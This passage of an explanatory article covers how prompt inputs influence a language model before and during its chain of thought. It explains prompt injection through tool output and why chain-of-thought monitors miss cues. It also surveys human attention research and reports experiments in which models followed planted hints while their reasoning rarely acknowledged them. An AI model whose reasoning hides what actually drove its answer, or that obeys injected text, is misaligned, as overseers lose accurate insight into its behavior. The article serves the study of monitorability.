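# Which inputs shape a model's behavior before its visible reasoning

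## How a model reads its input and what a monitor sees

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It writes a reply by repeating that prediction. Since 2024 the leading developers have also trained models to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This improves results on hard problems and gives anyone supervising the model something to read. A chain-of-thought monitor is a person or, usually, a second model that reads the reasoning and judges what drove the behavior.

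A model processes its whole prompt before it writes any reasoning, and parts of the prompt can change its answer without appearing in the text a monitor reads. Experiments can test which inputs do this, how strongly, and how often a monitor can catch them, but those experiments are hard to understand without some idea of how a model processes its input. One ordinary request is enough to show how this works.

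### Three authors, one sequence

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent (a model that can call software tools) whether a supplier's delivery terms fit company policy, and the software around the model immediately fetches the supplier's web page. The model's input then comes from three sources. The company that runs the agent wrote the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions and the policy. The employee wrote the user message. The supplier, or anyone else who could edit the page, wrote the page's text, which counts as tool output.

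Chat models, like other language models, continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. The software therefore joins the three texts into a single sequence and adds role tags that show whether each part came from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026), a paper on reproducing the published scores of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, describes one such format. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and each message has a role and a channel. The model writes its chain of thought on one channel, its tool calls on another and its answer to the user on a third. The markers belong to the same vocabulary as ordinary words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens in that vocabulary, including those the company added for the chat format.

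Role tags also indicate how much authority each part of the input has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the usual scheme in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. The standard architecture doesn't enforce this ranking. A role tag is only one or a few tokens in the sequence, and the model has to learn from training how much weight to give it. Ye and colleagues argue that models often go by how a passage sounds instead of by its tag, which they call role confusion.

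That weakness makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The text arrives in the user's own message in a direct injection and through a tool in an indirect one, for example as a sentence on the supplier's page that addresses the agent. Researchers often study the indirect kind in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle tasks such as email and travel booking while some tool outputs contain planted instructions.

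### Prefill and attention

Once the sequence is complete, the model processes all of it before writing anything, a step called prefill. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) timed this step in *PrefixBench-H100*, using a model of 7.6 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100 chip. When they put an 8,192-token text in front of each request and did not let the system reuse earlier work, the median wait for the first token rose from 25 to 345 milliseconds. The model spends nearly all of that wait computing on the prompt, and a monitor has no text to read yet.

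Prefill produces an activation for every token at each layer of the network. An activation is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token at that layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design from which nearly all current language models descend. In that original design, each vector had 512 numbers. At the start of the network, the vector reflects little beyond the token and its position. Later layers add context, so "terms" on a supplier's page ends up with a different vector from "terms" in a school calendar.

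The context comes in through attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

From each token's activation the model computes three further vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these vectors for all tokens. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may attend to, and divides each result by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the keys. (Dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Without the division almost all the weight could land on one token, which makes training difficult.) The softmax function turns the resulting scores $s_i$ into weights,

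$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and the update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The attention weight $w_i$ is thus the share of the total that one token gives to another.

Suppose a token attends to three others, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then a fourth token, D, joins the sequence with a score of 3.

| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight without D | Weight with D |
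|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | .665 | .237 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | .245 | .087 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | .090 | .032 |
| D | 3 | 20.086 | – | .644 |

The weights must add up to 1, so giving D .644 shrinks A, B and C to about 36% of their previous weights each. A's weight is still 2.7 times B's. If A stood for the company's policy and D for a phrase on the supplier's page, the policy's share of this update would have dropped from two thirds to under a quarter, although neither the policy nor its score changed. This doesn't necessarily make D more influential than A, because the weight only scales the value vector, and a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

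A model computes attention many times. Vaswani and colleagues used eight attention heads in each of six layers. Each head has its own learned matrices, so a token that gets a large weight in one head may get very little in another.

The order of the input also matters because, in the part of the transformer that generates text, a mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The supplier's page comes last in the example, so it cannot alter the activations of the system prompt. Everything after the page can draw on it, including the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its reply. Each layer's other component, a feed-forward network, processes every position separately, so a phrase on the page can influence that last position only through attention.

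The model uses the activation at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025), a paper on private inference, describes how one pass over the prompt yields the distribution for the first new token. The software draws the first token of the chain of thought from this distribution. By then, every part of the prompt has had a chance to influence what follows. The architecture does not determine whether the model has also, in effect, settled on an answer by that point.

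### The prompt stays within reach

Prefill does not use the prompt up. The model stores the keys and values of all prompt tokens in a cache and consults that cache again at every later step. *Moment-KV* (2026), which proposes a way to compress the cache during long replies, writes the ordinary, uncompressed case as

$$\Phi_t=\Phi^{p}\cup\Phi^{d}_t$$

where $\Phi^{p}$ holds the entries from the prompt and $\Phi^{d}_t$ those from the $t$ tokens generated so far. With a prompt of $M$ tokens, the newest token attends over $M+t$ entries.

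An input can therefore act before the reasoning and throughout it. The phrase on the supplier's page may bias the opening sentence, then the choice of which clause to examine, then the verdict. It can also affect the answer directly, because the final answer's tokens attend to the page as well as to the chain of thought. How much this matters depends on the task. The model can't reach some answers without written reasoning, as in a long calculation where it has to write down intermediate results. A yes-or-no judgment on delivery terms may need no written steps, and then the reasoning constrains the answer much less.

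Agents usually start to reason before they call any tool, and text that arrives later goes through its own prefill. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) describes this partial prefill for a user's follow-up messages, in which the new tokens attend to one another and to everything already in the cache. A tool output that arrives mid-run can be processed the same way. A long run thus contains many prefills, and some of them are not followed by reasoning. In a sample turn in *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, the model reasons, calls a weather tool, receives the result and answers without reasoning again. The chain of thought ended before the tool output arrived, so it could not have recorded what that output contributed to the answer.

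### How a monitor misses an influence

A cue is a detail in the prompt that should not affect the answer but may. Some papers call it a hint or a nudge. For example, the supplier's page might include a line in which the company calls itself the industry's most trusted name, and this line might tip the agent toward approval. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can miss this influence for quite different reasons.

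The line may have influenced the model before it wrote any text. After prefill, the activations at the end of the prompt could already make approval more likely, and the model would then write reasoning that supports a largely settled conclusion. Reading that reasoning carefully helps little, because it may be a good argument for approval and the evidence of the line's influence is in the activations.

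A line in the input can also influence the model while it reasons, without the reasoning ever mentioning it. For example, an agent may read one ambiguous clause generously, then another, and write only about the clauses. Each sentence may be accurate, but the reasoning still omits the line that changed the result. Experimenters expose such omissions by running the same question with and without the line.

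The model may also write that the supplier is widely trusted, as a reason for approval, and the monitor may not flag it. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a model openly stated that it had relied on misleading metadata in its prompt and the monitoring model labeled this a reasonable use of the information.

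These failures overlap. A model often also fails to mention an influence that took effect during prefill, though it could report it afterwards. Distinguishing the failures is still useful because a better monitor fixes only the last one.

A more suspicious monitor can raise many false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested six open models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with eight types of cue. By their measure of missed cases, the monitor failed to flag a switch to the cued answer in only 1.2% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the model. By their measure of false alarms, it flagged a model that had kept its original answer in 31% to 59% of cases. A monitor that flags so many cases will miss few, so the low miss rate is weak evidence of skill. The miss rate also combines cases where the reasoning didn't mention the cue with cases where the monitor misread the reasoning.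 The detection rate is more informative because it counts only the share of cue-driven changes in behavior that the monitor attributes to the cue, and vague suspicion doesn't qualify.

### What providers let a monitor read

Everything so far assumes that the monitor has access to the chain of thought, but outside the company that built the model, it often doesn't. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. A different model writes a summary, and the newer Claude models omit even that unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens of the models it serves to developers and supplies a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model generates its thoughts in full, but the interface returns only the final output by default and a summary of the thoughts as an option.

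A summary of a model's reasoning can also leave out an input that the reasoning mentioned. A summarizer might cut a passing remark about a supplier's reputation, for example, and a monitor reading the summary could not tell whether the model or the summarizer had omitted it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by default take available reasoning from earlier turns into account in later ones, so hidden reasoning that the user never saw can also shape the next answer.

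The companies can read their own models' reasoning in full, and anyone who runs an open-weight model such as gpt-oss can read all of its reasoning too. This helps explain why so much published work uses open models, which are often smaller than the ones people use every day.

### Faithfulness, monitorability and the tools of measurement

The faithfulness of written reasoning is easy to confuse with its monitorability. Faithfulness is how far the reasoning reflects what caused the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer some property of the model's behavior from the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning states that property. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, and rises when the monitor is more capable or the model's reasoning is easier to follow. It also depends on what the monitor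 can see, and OpenAI compared monitors that had only the chain of thought, only the actions and the answer, or all of the model's messages.

In the metadata case, the monitor failed even though the reasoning was faithful. Yang and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a model gives a plausible justification for the cued answer without admitting what led to it, and the monitor still flags it.

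When the text doesn't help, researchers examine the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector and converts it to a probability. A well-known problem is that the probe may learn style instead of role if every training example of user text also sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping identical passages in different role tags, so that the classes differed only in their tags.

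Even a clean probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. To find out what an activation causes, researchers have to change it. In steering, they replace an activation vector $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction they associate with some property and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In patching, they copy an activation from one run into another, for instance from a run without the supplier's boast into one with it. If the agent's verdict then flips, the activation that was replaced carried at least part of the boast's influence.

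Papers on probes and other detectors usually report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives two manipulated runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean runs 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four manipulated-clean pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not account for how rare positive cases are, though their rarity greatly affects the share of alarms that are false. If one run in a thousand contains an injection, a detector that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs will raise about 55 false alarms for every real one.

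## Human studies of selection before awareness

Psychologists have studied for decades how information that people can't report can still affect their behavior. People sense far more than they can act on or describe, so the brain has to select some of it for further processing. Pre-attentive selection is the part of this selection that happens before the person is aware of the item. Experiments on it provide tested ways to check whether an input was selected, whether it changed behavior and whether the person could report it. They don't show that a transformer works the same way, and any likeness between human attention and attention weights beyond the name needs its own evidence.

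### The unattended ear

Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, played one recorded message into a listener's right ear and a different one into the left. The listener had to repeat the right-ear message aloud while it was still playing, a technique now known as shadowing. Listeners found this easy, but afterwards they could say almost nothing about the left-ear message.

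Cherry varied the middle part of the left-ear signal to find out what listeners had picked up from it. He tested each listener only once, so that nobody knew which questions were coming. Listeners always recognized normal speech as speech and noticed a steady 400-hertz tone, and they nearly always noticed a change from a male to a female voice. None could name any word or phrase. When the left-ear speaker switched from English to German partway through, listeners said they didn't know the language but had assumed it was English.

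Five years later Donald Broadbent proposed a filter to explain results like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes the theory as two systems in series. The first has a large capacity and automatically registers the simple physical properties of everything that reaches the senses, such as pitch. The second has a much smaller capacity and identifies things and works out their meaning. A bottleneck between them lets through only what the person attends to. If this is right, the meaning of an ignored message cannot influence anything, because the brain never represents it.

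*Attention*, Wu's (2024) survey for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a well-known exception that Neville Moray found in 1959. When he put the listener's own name into the ignored message, it could capture the listener's attention. The effect isn't reliable. In a preregistered replication, 29% of participants reported hearing their name, and those who did made more errors in the words they were shadowing at that moment. Still, a name doesn't stand out by pitch or loudness, so some part of the brain must have recognized it before the listener attended to it.

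Cherry's paper also contains a similar, less-cited result. Cherry played the same recording to both ears, one several seconds behind the other, and slowly shortened the delay. Nearly all listeners eventually noticed that the unattended ear was getting the same words. They could hardly have noticed this unless their brains had identified those words.

Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) argued against Broadbent that a filter that can let a name through must be able to tell names from other words, so it would need a recognition system perhaps as complex as the one it was supposed to protect. They proposed instead that the brain fully analyzes nearly everything and that selection determines only what reaches awareness and memory, a view called late selection.

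Later evidence contradicted the pure forms of both theories. People can respond more slowly to something related to an item they have just ignored. This effect, called negative priming, can depend on the ignored item's meaning even when people can't say what the item was, which contradicts Broadbent's theory. But attention also changes activity in the lateral geniculate nuclei, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, which is far too early in processing to fit late selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nilli Lavie's load theory combines the two theories by making the bottleneck depend on the task. A perceptually demanding task uses up capacity early, so ignored items get little analysis, while an easy task leaves some capacity for processing them. Behavioral and brain measurements have supported the prediction that irrelevant items distract people less when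 the main task is demanding.

A word's meaning can also keep it out of awareness. In experiments described in PsyPost's *The human brain nonconsciously filters out negative spoken words when distracted*, distracted listeners noticed neutral words more often than negative ones, and a second experiment with 28 people had the same result. The samples are small, but if awareness of a word depends on its meaning, the brain must analyze some of that meaning before the listener becomes aware of the word.

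The disagreement lasted so long partly because of how researchers measured processing. Cherry asked people afterwards what they had heard, so a listener who had recognized a word and then forgotten it would have given the same answer as one who had never recognized it. Negative priming experiments avoid this problem by measuring a change in behavior, whatever the person reports.

### Search times, salience and competition

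Visual search experiments also rely on behavior instead of recollection. A person looks for a target in a display, and the experimenter measures how response time grows as items are added. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, used colored letters in displays of 1 to 30 items. People found a target with a unique feature, such as the only blue letter, about as quickly among 30 items as among five. When only a combination of features identified the target, such as a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, search time rose nearly linearly with the number of items.

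The slope of that line is informative. Suppose people check items one at a time and stop when they find the target. With $n$ items they must check all $n$ to be sure that the target is absent, but if it is present they find it after an average of

$$\frac{n+1}{2}$$

items. Each added item should therefore cost half as much time when the target is present as when it is absent. Treisman and Gelade found a ratio of 0.43 and estimated a scanning rate of about 60 milliseconds per item. At that rate a full check of 30 items takes about 1.8 seconds, and a successful search averages a little over 0.9 seconds, not counting the time to press a key.

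They proposed that the brain registers colors and shapes separately across the whole scene at once, but has to attend to one place at a time to work out which color goes with which shape. A straight-line increase in search time as items are added doesn't prove this, because a process that handles all items together but slows down as their number grows can produce the same slope. Forty years later, Kristjánsson (2020) described the theory as sometimes supported, sometimes corrected and still remarkably influential. Search times are useful whatever explains them, because they show which differences guide attention without effort and which ones a person has to look for.

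What makes an item stand out? Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur gave a computable answer in 1998 with the saliency map, which ranks every location in an image by how much it differs from its surroundings. Their model makes separate maps for intensity $I$, color $C$ and orientation $O$, and averages them:

$$S=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(N(I)+N(C)+N(O)\big)$$

The function $N$ favors maps with one strong peak. It rescales each map to the same maximum, $M$, then multiplies the whole map by $(M-\bar m)^2$, where $\bar m$ is the average height of the other peaks. With $M=1$, a scene with one red item among many green ones might have other color peaks averaging 0.1, which gives a factor of 0.81. If every item has a different color, the other peaks might average 0.9, and the factor drops to 0.01. The model attends to the highest point of $S$ first, then suppresses it and moves on to the next. The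 formula doesn't include the viewer's goals, so a given image always produces the same map.

The theory of biased competition explains how goals and salience can both affect what people attend to. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, begin with a task in which people report the black letters in a display and ignore letters in another color. People can do this, although both sets of letters reach the eye equally well. On their account, items in view compete for the same neurons, and an item that gains ground does so at the expense of the others. Salient items start with an advantage. A goal such as "black letters" gives an advantage to the items that match it, but doesn't settle the outcome. Desimone (1998) contrasts this account with the older picture of attention as a spotlight that brightens whatever it falls on. Under biased competition, how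 much an item gains from attention depends on what else is in view.

### The dispute over capture

Biased competition theory doesn't specify whether salience or goals determine what is selected when the two conflict. Two groups of researchers have argued about this for more than thirty years.

Jan Theeuwes and others hold that the most salient item captures attention whatever the person is trying to do. The main evidence comes from a task in which people look for, say, a diamond among circles. In some displays, one circle is a different color from the other items. Color has nothing to do with the task, yet people take longer to find the diamond when the odd-colored circle is there. *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* describes this slowing as the canonical finding of the field, along with brain recordings that show a strong response to the distractor. Theeuwes argues that people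 slow down because their attention goes to the odd circle first and has to be redirected.

Charles Folk and colleagues proposed in 1992 that an item captures attention only if it matches what the person is looking for. Capture is still involuntary on this view, but the person's goal determines what can cause it. In their experiments, a cue appeared just before the search display, in a location that did not predict where the target would be. A red cue drew attention when people were searching for a red target but had little effect when they were searching for something else.

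Each side can explain the other's results. Someone asked to find a diamond among circles can look for the odd one out instead, and an odd-colored circle also fits that description. If people search this way, the slowing is an effect of their goal. Researchers tested this by adding other shapes so that the target was no longer the only odd one, and the slowing largely disappeared. Theeuwes replied that such displays also make people search more slowly and over a smaller area at a time, which could leave the distractor outside the area they were attending to. Much of the argument is therefore about what people's goals were, since experimenters know the instruction they gave but have to infer the strategy each person used to follow it.

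Nicholas Gaspelin and Steven Luck have suggested a compromise, which *The Attentional Capture Debate* discusses from Theeuwes's side. They accept that a salient item always produces a signal that would draw attention, but argue that people can learn to suppress the signal before it does. Some of the evidence comes from displays that briefly flash letters on top of the items. People report fewer letters from the salient distractor than from ordinary ones, so it seems to get less attention.

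Sudden events may be an exception. Folk himself, with Roger Remington, found that an item that appeared abruptly captured attention even when people were searching for a color. *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets* found no such capture in new experiments, and suggests that capture may depend on the events being rare, since people quickly get used to them. It also notes that people can reduce, but not eliminate, the tendency of their eyes to jump to a sudden onset. *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression* (Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer, 2025) reports signs that people can suppress even a distractor whose features they can't predict, but still calls the wider question a matter of vigorous debate.

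For most practical purposes, the two sides differ little. Both accept that salience can influence where attention goes and that goals can limit this influence. They disagree about whether goals do so before the salient item has had any effect or only afterwards.

### Selection history

A 2011 experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues showed that past rewards can also influence attention, although both camps had assumed that only salience and goals did. People first learned to associate certain colors with a monetary reward. They then searched for an odd shape in a different task, where color was irrelevant and no longer earned anything. An item in a formerly rewarded color still slowed them down. It was less salient than the target and irrelevant to the goal, so neither theory predicted any effect. Anderson (2024), in *Trichotomy revisited*, reports that such effects can last for months.

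Psychologists call this third influence selection history, and it now covers more than reward. People keep noticing things they used to search for. They favor places where targets have often appeared and learn to ignore places where distractors have often appeared. After finding a target, they find similar ones more easily for the next few trials. Nobre and Gresch (2025), in *How the brain shifts between external and internal attention*, use much the same three-part division into salience, goals and different kinds of memory traces.

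Anderson, who helped to establish the third category, now argues for a single control system. One reason is that history covers several processes. Reward learning, habit and the learning of statistical regularities appear to be separate, and they may differ from one another as much as any of them differs from a goal. History is also hard to separate from goals. The effect of having just found a target fades within a few trials, much like a passing intention, while a goal that someone has pursued many times can rest on long-term memory. When people are free to choose how to search, reward and past frequencies also shape the strategy they choose.

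Anderson therefore proposes that goals and history both act through memory. To look for a red folder, a person has to keep red in mind, and this active memory amplifies red signals as they come in. A learned reward acts through a different memory system. In this theory, salience is the strength of a signal before memory acts on it, and an item's priority is the sum of that strength and memory's adjustments. Memory can raise or lower priority, but salience can only add to it. Anderson concludes that salient things capture attention but that salience is not a form of control.

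The argument is mostly about how to classify known results. Anderson agrees that goals, salience and history have distinct effects, so an experimenter would still need to vary all three. But if salience is only what remains when memory doesn't intervene, as the theory suggests, strong capture by a salient item may be a sign of a weak or poorly specified goal.

### Missing what is in plain view

People occupied with a task can also miss an unexpected object, even when they look straight at it. This is called inattentional blindness. In a study by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last case contained a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at the gorilla.

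*Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers that tested radiologists in this way. Some used clinically important objects, such as a large breast mass, so the absurdity of a gorilla can't fully explain the effect. Radiologists also miss things for other reasons, according to the review. For example, finding one abnormality makes them less likely to find a second.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help people notice unexpected objects. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a large gorilla in a fingerprint and asked professional analysts and novices to compare prints. The analysts missed the gorilla more often than the novices did. Robson and Tangen think this is probably a by-product of skill, since experts have learned to filter out whatever doesn't help them match prints.

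These studies show that people can fail to report an object in full view, even when they are looking directly at it. They don't show that the unseen object influenced anything. As far as anyone knows, the gorilla didn't change any diagnoses. Evidence of an unreported influence has to include both a change in behavior and the person's failure to say what caused it. The best-known human evidence of both comes from studies of choice.

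### Reasons that leave out the cause

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the stockings and never mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that position could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their judgments and instead offer an explanation that sounds plausible to them.

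*Stranger than Fiction* uses three imaginary customers to show that the shoppers' answers can be read in other ways. To the first, the right-hand pair looks brighter because of its position, and she accurately says that she chose it for its brightness. The second doesn't know why he chose his pair and makes up a reason. The third takes the question as a request to justify her choice, so she doesn't try to explain what caused it. Only the second fits Nisbett and Wilson's account, but none of the three mentions position, so someone who had only their answers would not learn that it affected the choice.

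Nisbett and Wilson also claimed less than people often think. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they doubted people's reports about causes, not reports about what they are currently thinking or feeling. On their view, a shopper knows that she likes the stockings but may be wrong about why.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that differed on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices to estimate the weights participants had used. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was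 .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of movies. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted .44 for the homes.

People might have inferred their weights from remembering their choices, without any inside knowledge. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* stresses how hard this is to rule out. Morris and colleagues tested it by showing each participant's choices to an observer and paying the observer for accuracy. The observers did worse than the participants, with average correlations lower by .17 for homes and .25 for movies. So people seem to know something about their own choices that observers can't see. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% named the right method, though guessing would have produced about 17%.

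The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues told people in advance to watch how they chose, and all nine attributes were plainly visible and were things a person might reasonably care about. A stocking's place in a row is not something a person would reasonably care about. People may be good at reporting the considerations they weigh deliberately but poor at reporting an influence they wouldn't recognize as a reason. A cue in a prompt resembles the second kind of influence.

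Choice blindness seems to go further, because people explain a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After each choice, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but three times they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people let 87% of the swaps pass at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the researchers found no significant difference between explanations of real and swapped choices on measures including certainty, detail and emotion.

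*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual assumption that people who don't mention a swap haven't noticed it. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and in eight of 30 trials the screen then showed the wrong one for five seconds. Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps immediately. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Counting both kinds of report, participants identified 92.1% of the swaps.

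Ten people never objected, but they later picked out an average of 6.7 swaps each, about as many as everyone else, so their silence had little to do with failing to notice. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

A sheet filled in after the explanation is weak evidence by itself, because people could have worked out the swaps in hindsight. Grassi and colleagues also tracked pupils, which widen with surprise. They widened more after swaps than after normal trials, even when the person said nothing at the time. Pupil size distinguished swapped from normal trials with 65.5% accuracy but did no better than chance at predicting which swaps a person would report. This suggests that people who kept quiet had reacted much like those who spoke up. But pupils can respond to things a person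 doesn't consciously register, so the result doesn't prove awareness. The experiment also gave people more time than the original and used no sleight of hand, so it doesn't show that Johansson's participants had noticed.

It shows that a person may give an incomplete explanation because they don't know what happened, or because they know and don't mention it. The words can be the same in both cases, and it took a measurement of the body to tell which was which.

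### Four questions for models

The human experiments suggest four questions about a language model. The earlier example of the web page where the supplier calls itself the industry's most trusted name can illustrate each one.

1. Does surface salience draw weight? An experimenter could keep the meaning of the supplier's line fixed and change only its formatting, its position or how unusual it looks beside the text around it. The result to look for is a larger attention weight, a larger effect on the verdict or both.

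2. Does the task gate it? The same line could appear under two requests, one about delivery terms and one about the supplier's reputation. If it affects the verdict only in the second case, the model behaves as Folk's theory says people do. If it affects both equally, Theeuwes's is the closer match. As with people, the instruction is known, and what the model has learned to look for is not.

3. Does training history bias it? Training may have taught a model to favor certain kinds of text, such as confident claims or anything phrased like an instruction, much as Anderson's participants went on noticing colors that no longer paid. A test would compare models with different training, or one model before and after a stage of training, on the same prompt.

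4. Do reports omit it? If runs with and without the line show that it changed the verdict, the chain of thought should say so. Where the reasoning is silent, the choice-blindness studies add a further question: whether the model's activations contain information about the influence that the text leaves out.

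## Experiments that add one cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it

Some experiments on language models closely resemble the stocking study. An experimenter adds one detail to a prompt, checks whether the answer changes, and reads the chain of thought to see whether it gives that detail as a reason. One advantage over testing shoppers is that a model can answer the same question hundreds of times, with and without the detail, and have no memory of earlier attempts.

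If adding the cue doesn't change the answer, researchers exclude the case because there is no visible influence to report. If the answer changes, a judge (usually another language model) reads the reasoning and decides whether it mentions the cue as a reason for the answer.

### The first results

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested two cues that researchers still use. In one, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. In the other, they had the user suggest an answer. According to Yang and colleagues, the cues strongly influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning rarely acknowledged them. Those models had no training in extended reasoning, so there was some hope that reasoning models would do better.

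In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of their work. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, and others were statements that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When the models appeared to rely on a hint, Claude mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. The summary fairly cautions that a model could copy the hinted answer without reasoning about it, a shortcut that many real tasks don't offer.

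These percentages also depend on the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same reasoning in two ways and got 69.7% and 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about hints that appeal to the user's opinion. Comparing rates across studies is therefore risky, and it is safer to compare rates within a study, where the same judge reads both sides.

### Subtracting chance

Models usually sample their words at random, so an answer can change between two runs of the same prompt. An experimenter who attributes every change to the cue will underestimate how faithful the model is.

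Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. On a rerun without any hint, it would change 12 of its answers, spread evenly over the other three options, so four would switch to the option the experimenter plans to hint at. With the hint, 10 answers switch to that option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in three of them. About four of those 10 switches would have happened without the hint's influence, so the reasoning didn't need to mention it. Among the six or so switches that the hint caused, the rate of mentions is closer to 50%, compared with 30% among all 10.

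The problem gets worse if the hint points to the correct answer. A model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second try even without the hint, so switches that happen by chance tend to go to the hinted answer.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, estimate how many runs a cue must have influenced:

$$p_{\text{biased}}=\frac{p_{\text{cue}}-p_{\text{base}}}{1-p_{\text{base}}}$$

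Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is how often the model gives the favored answer without the cue, and $p_{\text{cue}}$ is how often it gives that answer with the cue. The formula assumes that every influenced run gives the favored answer and that the rest behave as they would have without the cue. If the favored answer goes from 50% to 80%, then $p_{\text{biased}}=0.3/0.5=0.6$. Out of 100 runs, 60 would have followed the cue and the other 40 would have split evenly, adding 20 more favored answers for a total of 80.

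The formula gives a total but doesn't identify which runs make it up. When a single run ends in the favored answer, nobody knows whether the cue was responsible. A monitor in a deployed system has the same problem and usually has only one run to read.

### Asking the model afterwards

A model's reasoning might omit a hint because the model never registered it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tried to check this by giving eleven models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, then asking whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. Under ordinary instructions, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but when asked afterward, the models said they had seen it in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

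That conclusion is too strong. The 20.7% covers all trials, including the many in which the model ignored the hint. In one of Mehta's examples, a model correctly explains what GDP stands for and doesn't mention a false tag that marks another option as verified, but the tag had no influence to report. The hint is also still in the context when the model is asked the follow-up question, so the model can find it then even if it played no part in the answer. Mehta also acknowledges that the question encourages models to say yes.

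Mehta's own counts also fit badly with the 99.4%. Among runs in which a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the paper lists 317 where the model denied the hint in the follow-up and 65 where it admitted it. Perhaps this is because the follow-up asked two things at once, and a model can say that it noticed a hint but deny any influence.

So the models could usually find a hint when asked about it, but they seldom volunteered it. Mehta tried to fix this with instructions, but the results were poor. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to only 21.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100% in the main experiment, but with that instruction they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. In a separate comparison,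 the same instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%.

### The same cue as an aside and as an instruction

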